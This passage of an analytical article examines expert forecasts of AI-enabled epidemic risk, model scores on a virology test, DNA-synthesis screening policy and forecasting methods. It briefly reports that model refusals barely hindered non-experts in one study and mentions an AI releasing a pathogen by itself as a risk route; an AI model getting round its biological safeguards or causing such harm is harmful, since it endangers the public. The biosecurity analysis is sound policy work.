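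The survey by Parry and colleagues gives some support to this explanation, because its scenarios were different amounts of the same thing and the median forecasts rose with the amount. They asked people to imagine that a future trial found different success rates among beginners who used AI for basic laboratory tasks. The median forecast of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the beginners succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The increase was almost linear, at about 0.02 percentage points of risk for each extra percentage point of beginners who succeeded.

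The same survey suggests that the 1.25% for influenza wasn't a chance result, since a different group gave almost the same figure for a 50% success rate. The comparison is only approximate, because the tasks in the trial fell short of making influenza virus and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that the VCT figure is the one that needs explaining.

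Respondents may also have raised their VCT forecast because they took the result as a sign of much wider AI progress. Most expected the result after 2030, so assuming it in early 2026 meant assuming that AI was at least four years ahead of what they expected.

This explains why the VCT forecast was high, but not why the influenza forecast was lower. An AI that had taught half of non-experts to make a virus by early 2026 would be a bigger surprise than the VCT result and a stronger sign of progress. The explanation works better if respondents pictured that ability arriving later. FRI's caption for the test results mentions the first quarter of 2026, but the caption for the influenza chart gives no date. If some respondents imagined the ability arriving shortly before 2028, they would have allowed less time for anyone to misuse it.

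An expert could also reasonably rank the VCT result higher. The VCT covers many areas of virology, and AI at that level could help trained scientists as well as beginners, whereas the influenza scenario involves one virus and only untrained people. An expert who worries most about state weapons programmes or accidents in professional laboratories might think that better advice for skilled people adds more risk than a large number of new amateurs.

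Alternatively, respondents may have had a single figure in mind for "AI becomes seriously useful in biology" and given roughly that figure each time. This would fit the results well, because the median was 1.5% for several different capabilities and 1.25% for the influenza scenario. The 1.5% would then reflect a general worry about powerful AI much more than the particular test.

Round numbers and separate answers together are probably enough to explain the reversal, and the general worry would explain why the figures are so close. Either way, the two medians are too similar to show which capability experts found more dangerous, so they give safeguard designers no good reason to conclude that a model's test score matters more than whether beginners can use it successfully.

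### When did respondents expect these capabilities?

Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the VCT only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

FRI discovered this through a baselining study, which measures how well people do on a test so that others can compare AI with them. It ran the study after the survey because the VCT scenario had produced such a large increase.

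Part of the explanation is that the VCT was not yet public, so respondents couldn't look up how existing models scored. OpenAI had released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, just as the survey was starting. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test, o1 scores 35% on the VCT, well above the experts' 22.1%. AI was probably ahead of the average virologist on this test before most respondents had answered, yet they expected it to take at least five more years to match the best team.

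Respondents also didn't know how well the best team would do, because FRI ran the baselining study after the survey. The model o3 matched the top team even though it got more than half of the full test wrong. Some respondents may have taken "matching a top team of virologists" to mean getting nearly everything right, and they would have expected such an AI to arrive later than one like o3.

If respondents imagined a more capable system than the one that met the condition, that affects the 1.5% as well as the dates, because their forecasts were for a more dangerous world than the one that followed. So 1.5% isn't automatically the experts' current forecast just because o3 passed the threshold, and the median baseline in FRI's later survey was still 0.3%.

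Respondents underestimated how fast AI would improve at answering difficult written questions about biology, but the results don't show that they also underestimated how fast it would become useful to an untrained person in a laboratory. FRI says that models have probably met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. It makes no such claim about the condition involving non-experts and influenza.

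### How do current models score?

Scores on the VCT have kept rising since o3:

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The o1 and Claude scores come from TakeOverBench, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from SecureBio's tests. The GPT-5.6 Sol score is in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Different groups may run the test slightly differently, so small gaps between the models' scores mean little.

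The increase has slowed. The best OpenAI score rose by about 9 percentage points in the four months from o1 to o3, and by about 10 in the following fourteen months. Possible reasons include that the remaining questions are harder or that some have disputed answers. Slower growth on this test doesn't show that models are improving more slowly at biology in general.

Models have also moved further ahead of human experts. In SecureBio's testing, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol then beat every expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. It scored about 60% on a test of molecular biology methods, general laboratory work that the VCT leaves out. It scored 68% on World Class Bio, which has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. That test requires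 written answers, so a model can't succeed by recognising the right option in a list.

Several newer models have scored higher than o3, so the survey's best-known condition no longer separates ordinary AI from unusually capable AI. A new survey would need a harder condition, and probably one closer to what people can do with a model's help. SecureBio has been moving in this direction. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) says a central aim of its work in 2025 was to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and assess whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

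SecureBio also had three experienced scientists spend about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found its scientific reasoning impressive, and it proposed experiments much like those in a then-unpublished study. But it sometimes misread papers and, when questioned further, defended the wrong conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. Unlike a virologist, a beginner probably couldn't catch such a mistake.

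## How far did respondents think safeguards would lower the risk?

FRI asked about safeguards in two versions of the influenza scenario, with 10% or 50% of non-experts able to make the virus. In the 50% case, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both the protections on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders.

The assumed AI ability raised the forecast risk from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards lowered it to 0.4%. The safeguards therefore removed about 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total risk.

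The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two measures together also brought the forecast close to the baseline in the 10% case. The text of its memo gives no number for that case. It also gives none for either measure alone, so a government deciding which to adopt first can't tell from the 0.4% how much each contributed.

Some arithmetic shows how good the measures would have to be. A would-be attacker in this scenario needs both advice from a model and material from a supplier, which gives two chances to stop them. Suppose that each measure blocks the same share of the added risk and that the two fail independently. About 10.5% of the added risk remains, so each measure lets through:

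√0.105 ≈ 32%

Each measure would then have to block about 68%. But their failures may well be connected, because a group with enough skill and money to defeat one measure is more likely than most to defeat the other. In that case, each would have to block more than 68% to bring the forecast down to 0.4%.

### What the 0.4% assumes

The forecast of 0.4% applies to a world where both measures are in force. Respondents could give that answer while thinking that such a world was very unlikely. If q is the chance that both measures are in force by 2028, and the alternative is neither, the overall forecast in the 50% case is:

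q × 0.4% + (1 − q) × 1.25%

If the safeguards have a 50% chance of being adopted, the risk is about 0.83%, and if they have a 10% chance, it is about 1.17%. The chance of adoption would have to be 76% to lower the risk to 0.6%, twice the baseline. TIME's news story said the safeguards could bring the risk down to 0.4% "if implemented". A summary that omits those two words would present 0.4% as a forecast of the actual risk rather than the risk if the safeguards are adopted.

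The effect of partial adoption is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. If so, screening by 90% of suppliers might provide much less than 90% of the benefit. This seems right for a capable attacker willing to search for such a supplier, but less convincing for the non-experts in FRI's scenario, some of whom would give up or attract attention after a first refusal.

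FRI doesn't report in its summaries whether respondents allowed for evasion, suppliers that ignore the law, or models already in circulation. They had reason to, because they were asked to assume that major economies "required" companies to screen orders, and some companies might not comply or screening might miss some dangerous orders. Companies could also institute protection against jailbreaking that later turned out to be weak. The remaining 0.1 percentage points above the baseline may be an allowance for such failures, but it is small, and some respondents may have taken the question to mean that the safeguards worked.

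It is also unclear what the AI safeguards were supposed to change. Respondents had already assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. If half could still make it after companies safeguarded their models, the safeguards would do little about influenza, and most of the reduction in risk would have to come from screening. If the 50% instead describes what people could do with an unprotected model, the safeguards would remove the ability that raised the risk. The second reading makes a forecast as low as 0.4% much easier to explain.

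Comparing the 0.4% with the baseline may also overstate the safeguards' effect. Mandatory screening would make deliberate attacks harder whether or not the attacker used AI, so it should lower the baseline. A fairer comparison is with a world that has the safeguards but not the assumed AI ability. Suppose the median forecast for that world were 0.2%. AI would then still double the risk, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the risk that AI added. How much screening would lower the baseline depends on how much of that risk respondents attributed to accidents in professional laboratories, which screening would do little to prevent.

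In the main text of its release post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the AI measure as a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, together with protection against jailbreaking. The post's list of key findings mentions only the protection against jailbreaking, so someone who read only the list could conclude that 0.4% is achievable while companies continue to publish the weights of their best models. The longer description is probably accurate, since TIME's account of the study also includes limits on open-weight models. These limits may be the hardest part of the package to achieve.

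### Who has to screen orders in late 2026?

When FRI ran the survey, screening in the United States was largely voluntary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained in a policy brief that many American suppliers screened anyway, but some American suppliers and many foreign ones did not, to save money. Suppliers that screened therefore had to compete with others that avoided the cost.

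The US government had begun to change this through research funding. Under a 2024 framework, agencies that fund life sciences research would require recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening rules, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Parts of the framework were due to take effect in April 2025. The Trump administration dropped it that year and promised a stronger replacement.

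The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the requirements in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check who its customers are, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Funding recipients must also get their benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory, from certified suppliers, and these machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

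An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it should be in force throughout the year FRI asked about.

However, the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a large gap for FRI's scenario, because a non-expert planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal research grant. The policy could still affect such a person indirectly, since a supplier that serves both universities and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, though it doesn't have to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

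Specialists welcomed the policy, with reservations. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised reactions first reported by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines, but doesn't require it.

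Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for pandemics, whether natural or human-caused. FRI's two measures include nothing like this, although it could also lower the forecast risk. Whether the survey's event occurs depends on the death toll, so a government can make it less likely by preventing outbreaks or by saving more lives once one has started.

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen orders to every supplier in the country. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law soon after the new term begins in January 2027. Mandatory screening has broad support. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.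 The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also recommends that screening cover private orders. If a law passed in early 2027 and gave the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, as NTI proposes, the rules might not arrive until 2028.

FRI's scenario required such laws in "major economies", not only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She expects American rules to spread screening abroad mainly through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers. Under the present policy, a foreign supplier that refuses to screen loses only federally funded customers, so this effect would be much stronger if the rules covered the whole American market.

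China matters a great deal here because it has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the US–China talks on AI, arguing that it costs AI developers almost nothing and that neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. An agreement would bring the world closer to FRI's scenario than any change to American law alone.

The effect of a legal duty to screen also depends on how well the screening works. Suppliers have traditionally compared orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says this is increasingly insufficient as AI tools for biological design improve. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes list-based screening as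 uneven and recommends a standardised system that itself uses AI. The new American policy partly addresses these problems, as NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test how well the screeners work. Respondents who answered in early 2025 may have pictured better or worse screening than suppliers will have in 2028.

### Can companies still keep dangerous capabilities private?

The scenario's AI safeguards are further from being in place than its screening safeguards. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported that, as of July 2026, the United States had no federal framework requiring developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. Requiring all frontier models to be proprietary would go much further than requiring developers to test them.

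Such a rule would also need international support, because an American ban on open weights would leave Chinese models available for download, including in the United States. ChinaTalk describes Chinese AI development as more open than American development, and therefore harder to control through safeguards on the models. It also describes Chinese developers as worse at preventing their models from giving out dangerous biological information.

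Timing also matters, because a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an open model had already given non-experts the ability described in FRI's scenario, a rule introduced afterwards would protect people only from later models.

A rule on proprietary models can restrict access to a capability while open models lack it, so the gap between the best closed and open models is crucial to a forecast about 2028. If open models were one year behind, a capability that closed models reached in early 2026 would be available for download by early 2027, but if they were three years behind, it would not be available until 2029. The VCT result leaves less time, because o3 had already achieved it by April 2025. An open model will match it before 2028 begins unless open developers take more than two and a half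 years to catch up. That wouldn't show that the model could help half of non-experts make a virus, but a rule on proprietary models would no longer keep the survey's best-known capability from the public.

Developers of closed models have biological safeguards, and TIME reported that researchers interviewed for FRI's study welcomed efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their models from helping with bioweapons. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies these safeguards and notes that developers have committed to researching, testing and sharing them. But a commitment is easier to abandon than a legal requirement, and a company under commercial pressure may weaken safeguards that also hinder legitimate biologists.

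Some evidence suggests that refusals alone have been a weak barrier. In a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers, non-experts used language models for biosecurity-related tasks on a computer. They outperformed trained experts on several of the tests, and the models' refusals did not appear to make a meaningful difference. The study didn't involve laboratory work, and stronger safeguards might have produced a different result. Still, someone who answered 0.4% because they expected refusals to stop most non-experts should probably raise their forecast.

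FRI's AI measures also leave out specialised biological AI tools, because they apply only to frontier language models. These tools help scientists design or analyse proteins and genes, and many aren't chatbots. Many are already open and few have safeguards, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), which summarises an international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The tools are probably more useful to trained scientists than to the beginners in the influenza scenario, but FRI's forecast covers epidemics caused by anyone.

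## How do forecasters combine a historical rate with an assumed capability?

Suppose a respondent gives a baseline forecast of 0.3% and then has to assume that AI matches the best virologists. They could reach 1.5% in at least three ways: by multiplying 0.3% by five, adding 1.2 percentage points, or ignoring the baseline and estimating the risk from scratch.

Multiplying the historical rate makes sense for a forecaster who thinks AI mainly helps attempts that would have happened anyway. If each attempt becomes five times as likely to cause an epidemic, the total risk is about five times as high. This method works only if the starting rate is above zero, so a forecaster who counts no deliberate epidemics since 1945 must first estimate a nonzero rate from that count.

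Adding to the historical rate makes sense for a forecaster who thinks AI mainly enables more people to cause an epidemic. The forecaster would then assume that the risk from accidents, governments and trained scientists stays the same, and that the extra risk depends on how many beginners AI has enabled and how many of them want to cause harm. Righetti (2025) takes roughly this approach in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and estimates how many more people could make a virus with AI's help.

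Starting afresh, without looking back at the first answer, makes sense for a forecaster who thinks past attacks and accidents are a poor guide to a world with such AI. They would estimate the risk from what they believe about AI, attackers and defences in 2028.

The method makes no difference for a respondent who started at 0.3%, but it matters a great deal for everyone else:

| Method | Baseline 0.01% | Baseline 0.3% | Baseline 1% |
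|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 5 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Add 1.2 percentage points | 1.21% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Estimate afresh at 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

If everyone multiplied by the same factor, experts whose baselines differed a hundredfold would give conditional forecasts that also differed a hundredfold. If everyone added the same amount, the ratio between their forecasts would be much smaller, and the people with the lowest baselines would have by far the largest proportional increases. If everyone started afresh, knowing a respondent's baseline wouldn't help to predict their conditional forecast. In practice, factors and additions would vary between people, but a plot of each expert's two answers should still show which method was most common. The group medians can't show this, because all three methods can turn 0.3% into 1.5%.

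With both protections in place, the median forecast fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline. This is some evidence that respondents didn't estimate the risk from scratch, since those who had forgotten their first answer would have had no particular reason to return to it. But they could have either multiplied the baseline by a factor or added an amount to it, because good safeguards could cancel most of the increase in either case.

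The survey by Parry and colleagues is more useful because it varied the size of the assumed capability. The median forecast was 0.3% when the assumed success rate for beginners was 5%, 0.7% when it was 25%, and 1.3% when it was 50%. If respondents had multiplied the risk in proportion to the success rate, the last two forecasts would have been 1.5% and 3%. Adding a fixed amount for each further percentage point of success fits much better. If that amount is chosen to match the first and last forecasts, it gives 0.74% for the middle one.

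Respondents thought success in the trial was strongly related to being able to make an influenza virus, and less strongly to the risk of an outbreak. Further barriers between making a virus and causing an epidemic don't by themselves explain why the risk rose so little. If one capable beginner in a million caused an epidemic each year, ten times as many capable beginners would still mean ten times the risk. The total risk rises by less than that if some of it doesn't come from beginners, or if the additional beginners are less dangerous than the first ones.

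This makes adding the most plausible explanation of the later survey, but respondents could have multiplied by smaller factors of about 2.3 and 4.3, and the people who answered in 2025 may have reasoned differently.

### When are 0.3% and 1.5% consistent?

Whichever method respondents used, the formula that ties a baseline to its conditional forecasts, known as the law of total probability, limits which pairs of answers make sense. Solved for the risk of an epidemic (E) without the capability (C), it becomes:

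P(E | not C) = [P(E) − P(E | C) × P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

For one forecaster who answered 0.3% and 1.5%, the result depends on how likely they thought the capability was:

| Chance of the capability | Risk without it | Risk with it, as a multiple | Share of the baseline that comes from futures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.28% | 5.4 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | no limit | 100% |

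At 20%, futures with the capability account for the whole baseline, and above that the two answers contradict each other.

The fivefold rise in risk is relative to the baseline forecast, which already allows for some chance that models gain the capability. The rise is larger relative to a world without the capability, and is ninefold for a forecaster who gave the capability a 10% chance.

Most respondents expected the VCT result after 2030, so many probably belong near the top of the table. A forecaster whose middle estimate was 2032 might still have allowed a 2% or 5% chance of a surprisingly early result, and could then hold both 0.3% and 1.5% without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when each capability would arrive, so it could check many respondents' answers individually for consistency.

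The group medians are no substitute for that check, as three hypothetical forecasters show:

| Forecaster | Chance of the capability | Baseline | Forecast with the capability | Implied forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| B | 30% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.21% |
| C | 40% | 2% | 4% | 0.67% |

The forecasts in each row are consistent with one another, but the medians are not. They are a 30% chance of the capability, a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5%, and no one person could consistently hold all three. This happens because the middle answer comes from B in the first two columns of forecasts and from A in the third.

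The same rule works in reverse. Someone who thinks the capability makes an epidemic five times as likely must also think that an epidemic would make it five times as likely that the capability had arrived. If they gave the capability a 10% chance and then learned only that a human-caused epidemic had occurred in 2028, they should raise that chance to 50%. A conditional probability describes how two events go together, whether or not one causes the other, so this holds even though the epidemic couldn't have caused an AI result two years earlier.

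### Does the capability cause the risk or signal it?

An early VCT result could go with a higher risk of an epidemic partly because both result from fast progress in AI. Similarly, a storm is more likely when a barometer falls because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down would not make a storm more likely.

Statisticians mark this difference by writing P(E | C) for the probability of an epidemic among the futures in which the capability arrives, and P(E | do(C)) for the probability if someone brought the capability about and changed nothing else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of such interventions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that could help assess catastrophic risks from AI.

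The two probabilities can be far apart. Imagine a forecaster who divides the possible futures into 100 equally likely ones:

| AI progress in general | Virology capability by early 2026? | Number of futures | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 9 | 1.6% |
| Slow | Yes | 1 | 0.5% |
| Fast | No | 5 | 1.2% |
| Slow | No | 85 | 0.1% |

The average risk is about 1.5% in the ten futures with the capability, 0.16% in the other ninety, and 0.29% across all 100, so this forecaster's answers would be very close to the published medians. But the capability adds only 0.4 percentage points to the risk at either speed of progress. Most of the difference between the two groups arises because progress is fast in nine of the ten futures with the capability and in only five of the other ninety.

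Giving AI this one skill in all 100 futures, without changing the speed of progress, would make the average risk about 0.65%. Removing the skill from all of them would make it about 0.25%. The causal effect of the skill is therefore about 0.4 percentage points, much smaller than the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

This matters for anyone using the survey to choose safeguards. In the example, if a developer's models had the virology skill, removing it would lower the risk from 1.5% to about 1.1%. A policymaker who assumed that the skill had caused the whole rise would expect the risk to fall back to 0.3%. The numbers in the table are invented, and another forecaster could give the same 0.3% and 1.5% while thinking that the skill itself causes nearly all the harm.

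Parry and colleagues say their survey respondents saw the laboratory trial as a relevant signal of outbreak risk. A trial of beginners doing basic tasks doesn't cause outbreaks, so the forecasts rose with the assumed success rate because respondents took it as information about what AI could do for people outside the trial. A VCT score is even further removed from outbreaks, since it is only a test result.

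Respondents have less to infer in the influenza scenario, because laboratory success is one of its assumptions. They could still conclude that an AI with this effect would also be good at other tasks, such as planning.

The signal can also lower a forecast, because someone who assumes a surprising AI result in early 2026 may expect governments and companies to take the danger seriously sooner. The rise in their forecast would then understate the harm the capability does by itself.

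A survey could try to separate the two effects by asking respondents to assume the virology result while the rest of AI progresses as they had expected. Respondents might find this hard to imagine, because general improvements in AI tend to help with many subjects at once. The survey could also ask about an equally surprising result in a field unrelated to disease, such as mathematics. If the epidemic forecast rose nearly as much as it did for the virology result, respondents would mostly be reacting to the speed of AI progress.

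Analysts can also draw the assumed causes as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues write that a network makes the causal assumptions explicit and lets analysts update it as evidence arrives. They also warn that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates for one. Even the small example above needs four risk estimates and a probability for each kind of future, whereas the 2025 survey asked for one number per scenario.

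### Could the way FRI asked have produced the rise?

People's estimates can depend on how a survey asks for them, especially when they have little information. One well-known effect is anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to a number the person has just seen. In a 1974 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

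The 2025 respondents had a more sensible anchor, their own baseline of 0.3%, but they gave it just before the conditional questions. Anchoring would pull their conditional forecasts towards that baseline. This could explain why the forecasts didn't rise further, and why the forecast with safeguards was so close to the baseline, but it can't explain why they rose at all. If anchoring was strong, respondents would have given more than 1.5% without a baseline question. A survey could test this by asking half its respondents only the conditional question.

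Respondents may also have felt that they ought to change their answer. Being asked for the risk again after reading about a new AI capability implies that the capability matters, and repeating 0.3% thirteen times after hours of work might seem like a failure to engage. The later survey gives some reassurance, because the median stayed at 0.3% in the scenario where AI gave beginners no large advantage, so respondents were willing to leave their forecasts alone when they had no reason to raise them. But that scenario described a disappointing result, and people may find it harder to say that an impressive one changes nothing.

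The median was 1.5% for several capabilities, so the results don't support the related worry that respondents felt they had to give each scenario a different number. Individuals could have varied their answers in ways that cancelled out in the medians, but there was no general effort to rank the scenarios by danger.

The most serious difficulty is that people struggle to distinguish between very small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked members of the public about accidents at a chemical plant. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with other risks, to judge differences between low probabilities. Biosecurity experts and superforecasters should do better, but few have learned whether a forecast of 0.3% should have been 1.5%.

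A respondent who vaguely feels that an epidemic is "very unlikely" without the capability and "unlikely but worrying" with it might estimate the probabilities at 0.3% and 1.5%, a fivefold rise, or just as easily at 0.1% and 2%, a twentyfold rise. The direction of the change would then be much more reliable than its size.

Asking for the same forecast in several forms would help to test this. At a constant annual risk, 0.3% a year is about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year is about 14%. A respondent who gave 0.3% without the capability and 1.5% with it for one year, but 3% and 5% for a decade, would not have a settled view of how much AI matters. Respondents could also estimate directly how many times more likely the capability makes an epidemic, and compare that with the ratio of their two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among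 its upcoming work in its release post.

None of these effects explains the whole rise well. Anchoring would make the rise smaller, and forecasts in the later survey varied with the size of the capability in a fairly orderly way. But forecasters' difficulty with small probabilities could easily turn a threefold or tenfold change into a fivefold one, so the exact multiple is not very reliable.

### What did forecasters write in 2022?

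FRI's memo and release post on the 2025 survey give numbers but don't quote respondents' reasons, so the explanations above of how people reached 1.5% are inferences. FRI did publish reasons from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams. Each team wrote the strongest argument for its median, arguments for lower and higher forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises what the teams wrote about disease.

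For natural pandemics, the teams started with a historical rate and adjusted it. They estimated how often a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, most often putting the rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. (This is close to the 2025 baseline only by coincidence, since the event here is natural and far larger.) Several teams calculated that this rate gives a 20–24% chance by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, uses a similar figure of about 25% a century.

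The median final forecast was 3.63% for superforecasters, roughly a sixth of the historical figure, and 8.14% for experts on biological risk, a little over a third of it. Their main reason for going lower was better medicine, including vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity, as when smallpox reached the Americas, and that with so much travel today, a comparable disaster would need a new human pathogen. As reasons for a higher forecast, teams mentioned ageing populations, changes in climate and land use, and faster spread through travel.

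The write-ups don't show anyone multiplying a base rate by a factor below one, although this looks like that calculation. Forecasters often listed considerations without saying how much weight each deserved. They described where they started and in which direction they moved, but the factor of six comes only from comparing the two figures.

The teams couldn't agree on which past attacks and accidents to count. Some wanted to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons. Others wanted to include suspected uses, failed attempts, or cases where an attacker would have used such a weapon if one had been available. They also disagreed about whether to count suspected laboratory escapes and near misses, and about how far back to look, which can greatly change the historical rate. For example, some historians have suggested that the Siege of Caffa in 1346 brought plague to Europe,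 which would make the Black Death a consequence of biological warfare, though several sources consider this unlikely.

Most forecasters counted only events that would have met the question's own definition. This gave them a base rate of zero for most kinds of attack, and yet they didn't all forecast zero:

| Event, and how FRI measured it | Superforecasters' median | Biological risk experts' median |
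|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state groups killing at least 1,000, expected number by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks by states killing at least 1,000, expected number by 2050 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attacks by non-state groups killing at least 100,000, expected number by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Attacks by states killing at least 100,000, expected number by 2050 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000, expected number by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
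| Engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity within five years, probability | 0.8% | 3% |

No non-state group is suspected of having killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, but the experts expected two such attacks by 2050. They can't have reached that number by scaling up the historical rate, because that rate is zero. They must have added expected attacks by new attackers or built a new estimate. Their written reasons are consistent with this, since most teams thought that technology would enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen.

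Forecasters disagreed about how much the assumed AI capability would raise the risk. Many doubted that attackers would want a weapon they couldn't aim, and one wrote of "struggling to see the incentive" for a state to use one on a mass scale. Others thought that a country without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill as many people as possible. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and whether someone who had one would succeed in using it. A forecaster who thinks lack of motive is the main obstacle would expect better AI advice to change little, while one who thinks many people have the motive but not the skill could expect it to raise the risk many times over.

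The superforecasters' figures for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths add up to about 0.19 expected attacks over about 28 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is more than twice the 2025 baseline, even though the 2022 questions didn't include accidents. The experts' median was zero for both kinds of attack, probably because the questions asked for a number of events. Someone answering in that format may well write zero for anything unlikely, even if they would put its annual probability at 0.3%. If so, the experts' zeros and the 2025 baseline could reflect much the same belief.

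The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than superforecasters did, and their median probability of one causing extinction was 1%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.01%. But they expected fewer attacks killing 100,000 people than the superforecasters did. The FRI post suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall forecasts with those for particular routes. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. Either explanation would be relevant to the 2025 survey, where respondents also answered related questions separately.

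We can't settle this from the forecasters' written reasons, because FRI didn't collect any for the catastrophe and extinction questions, in case a detailed discussion gave someone dangerous ideas. The expert figures for those questions come from only seven people. When a reader of Williams's post asked how the experts had been chosen, the research team said the experts were probably more worried about catastrophic risks than people at a typical global health security conference.

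*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament did not materially change each other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. That makes it less likely that either group had overlooked a decisive fact. The groups may have weighed the same considerations differently, or started from general beliefs about catastrophe that they never wrote down.

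### How did one forecaster approach the RAND question?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether human bioengineering will cause a major outbreak among people, animals or plants before 2030. In a public comment on the question, one forecaster says there is no historical base rate and instead works through the possible routes to an outbreak.

These forecasters consider deliberate use of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic the least likely route to a human-caused epidemic, because such a weapon is unpredictable and could harm whoever released it. They expect that anyone who tried would be a "lone wolf", who would almost certainly fail for lack of knowledge, equipment and materials. They think the main danger is an accident at an existing laboratory, perhaps one in which a slightly altered version of a known virus infects a researcher and spreads.

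The forecaster builds this estimate from scratch but initially anchors it to the stricter reading of the question that the crowd seems to use. The forecaster thinks others may have overlooked outbreaks of plant disease, which the question's wording might include, and plans to consider a higher figure after asking for clarification.

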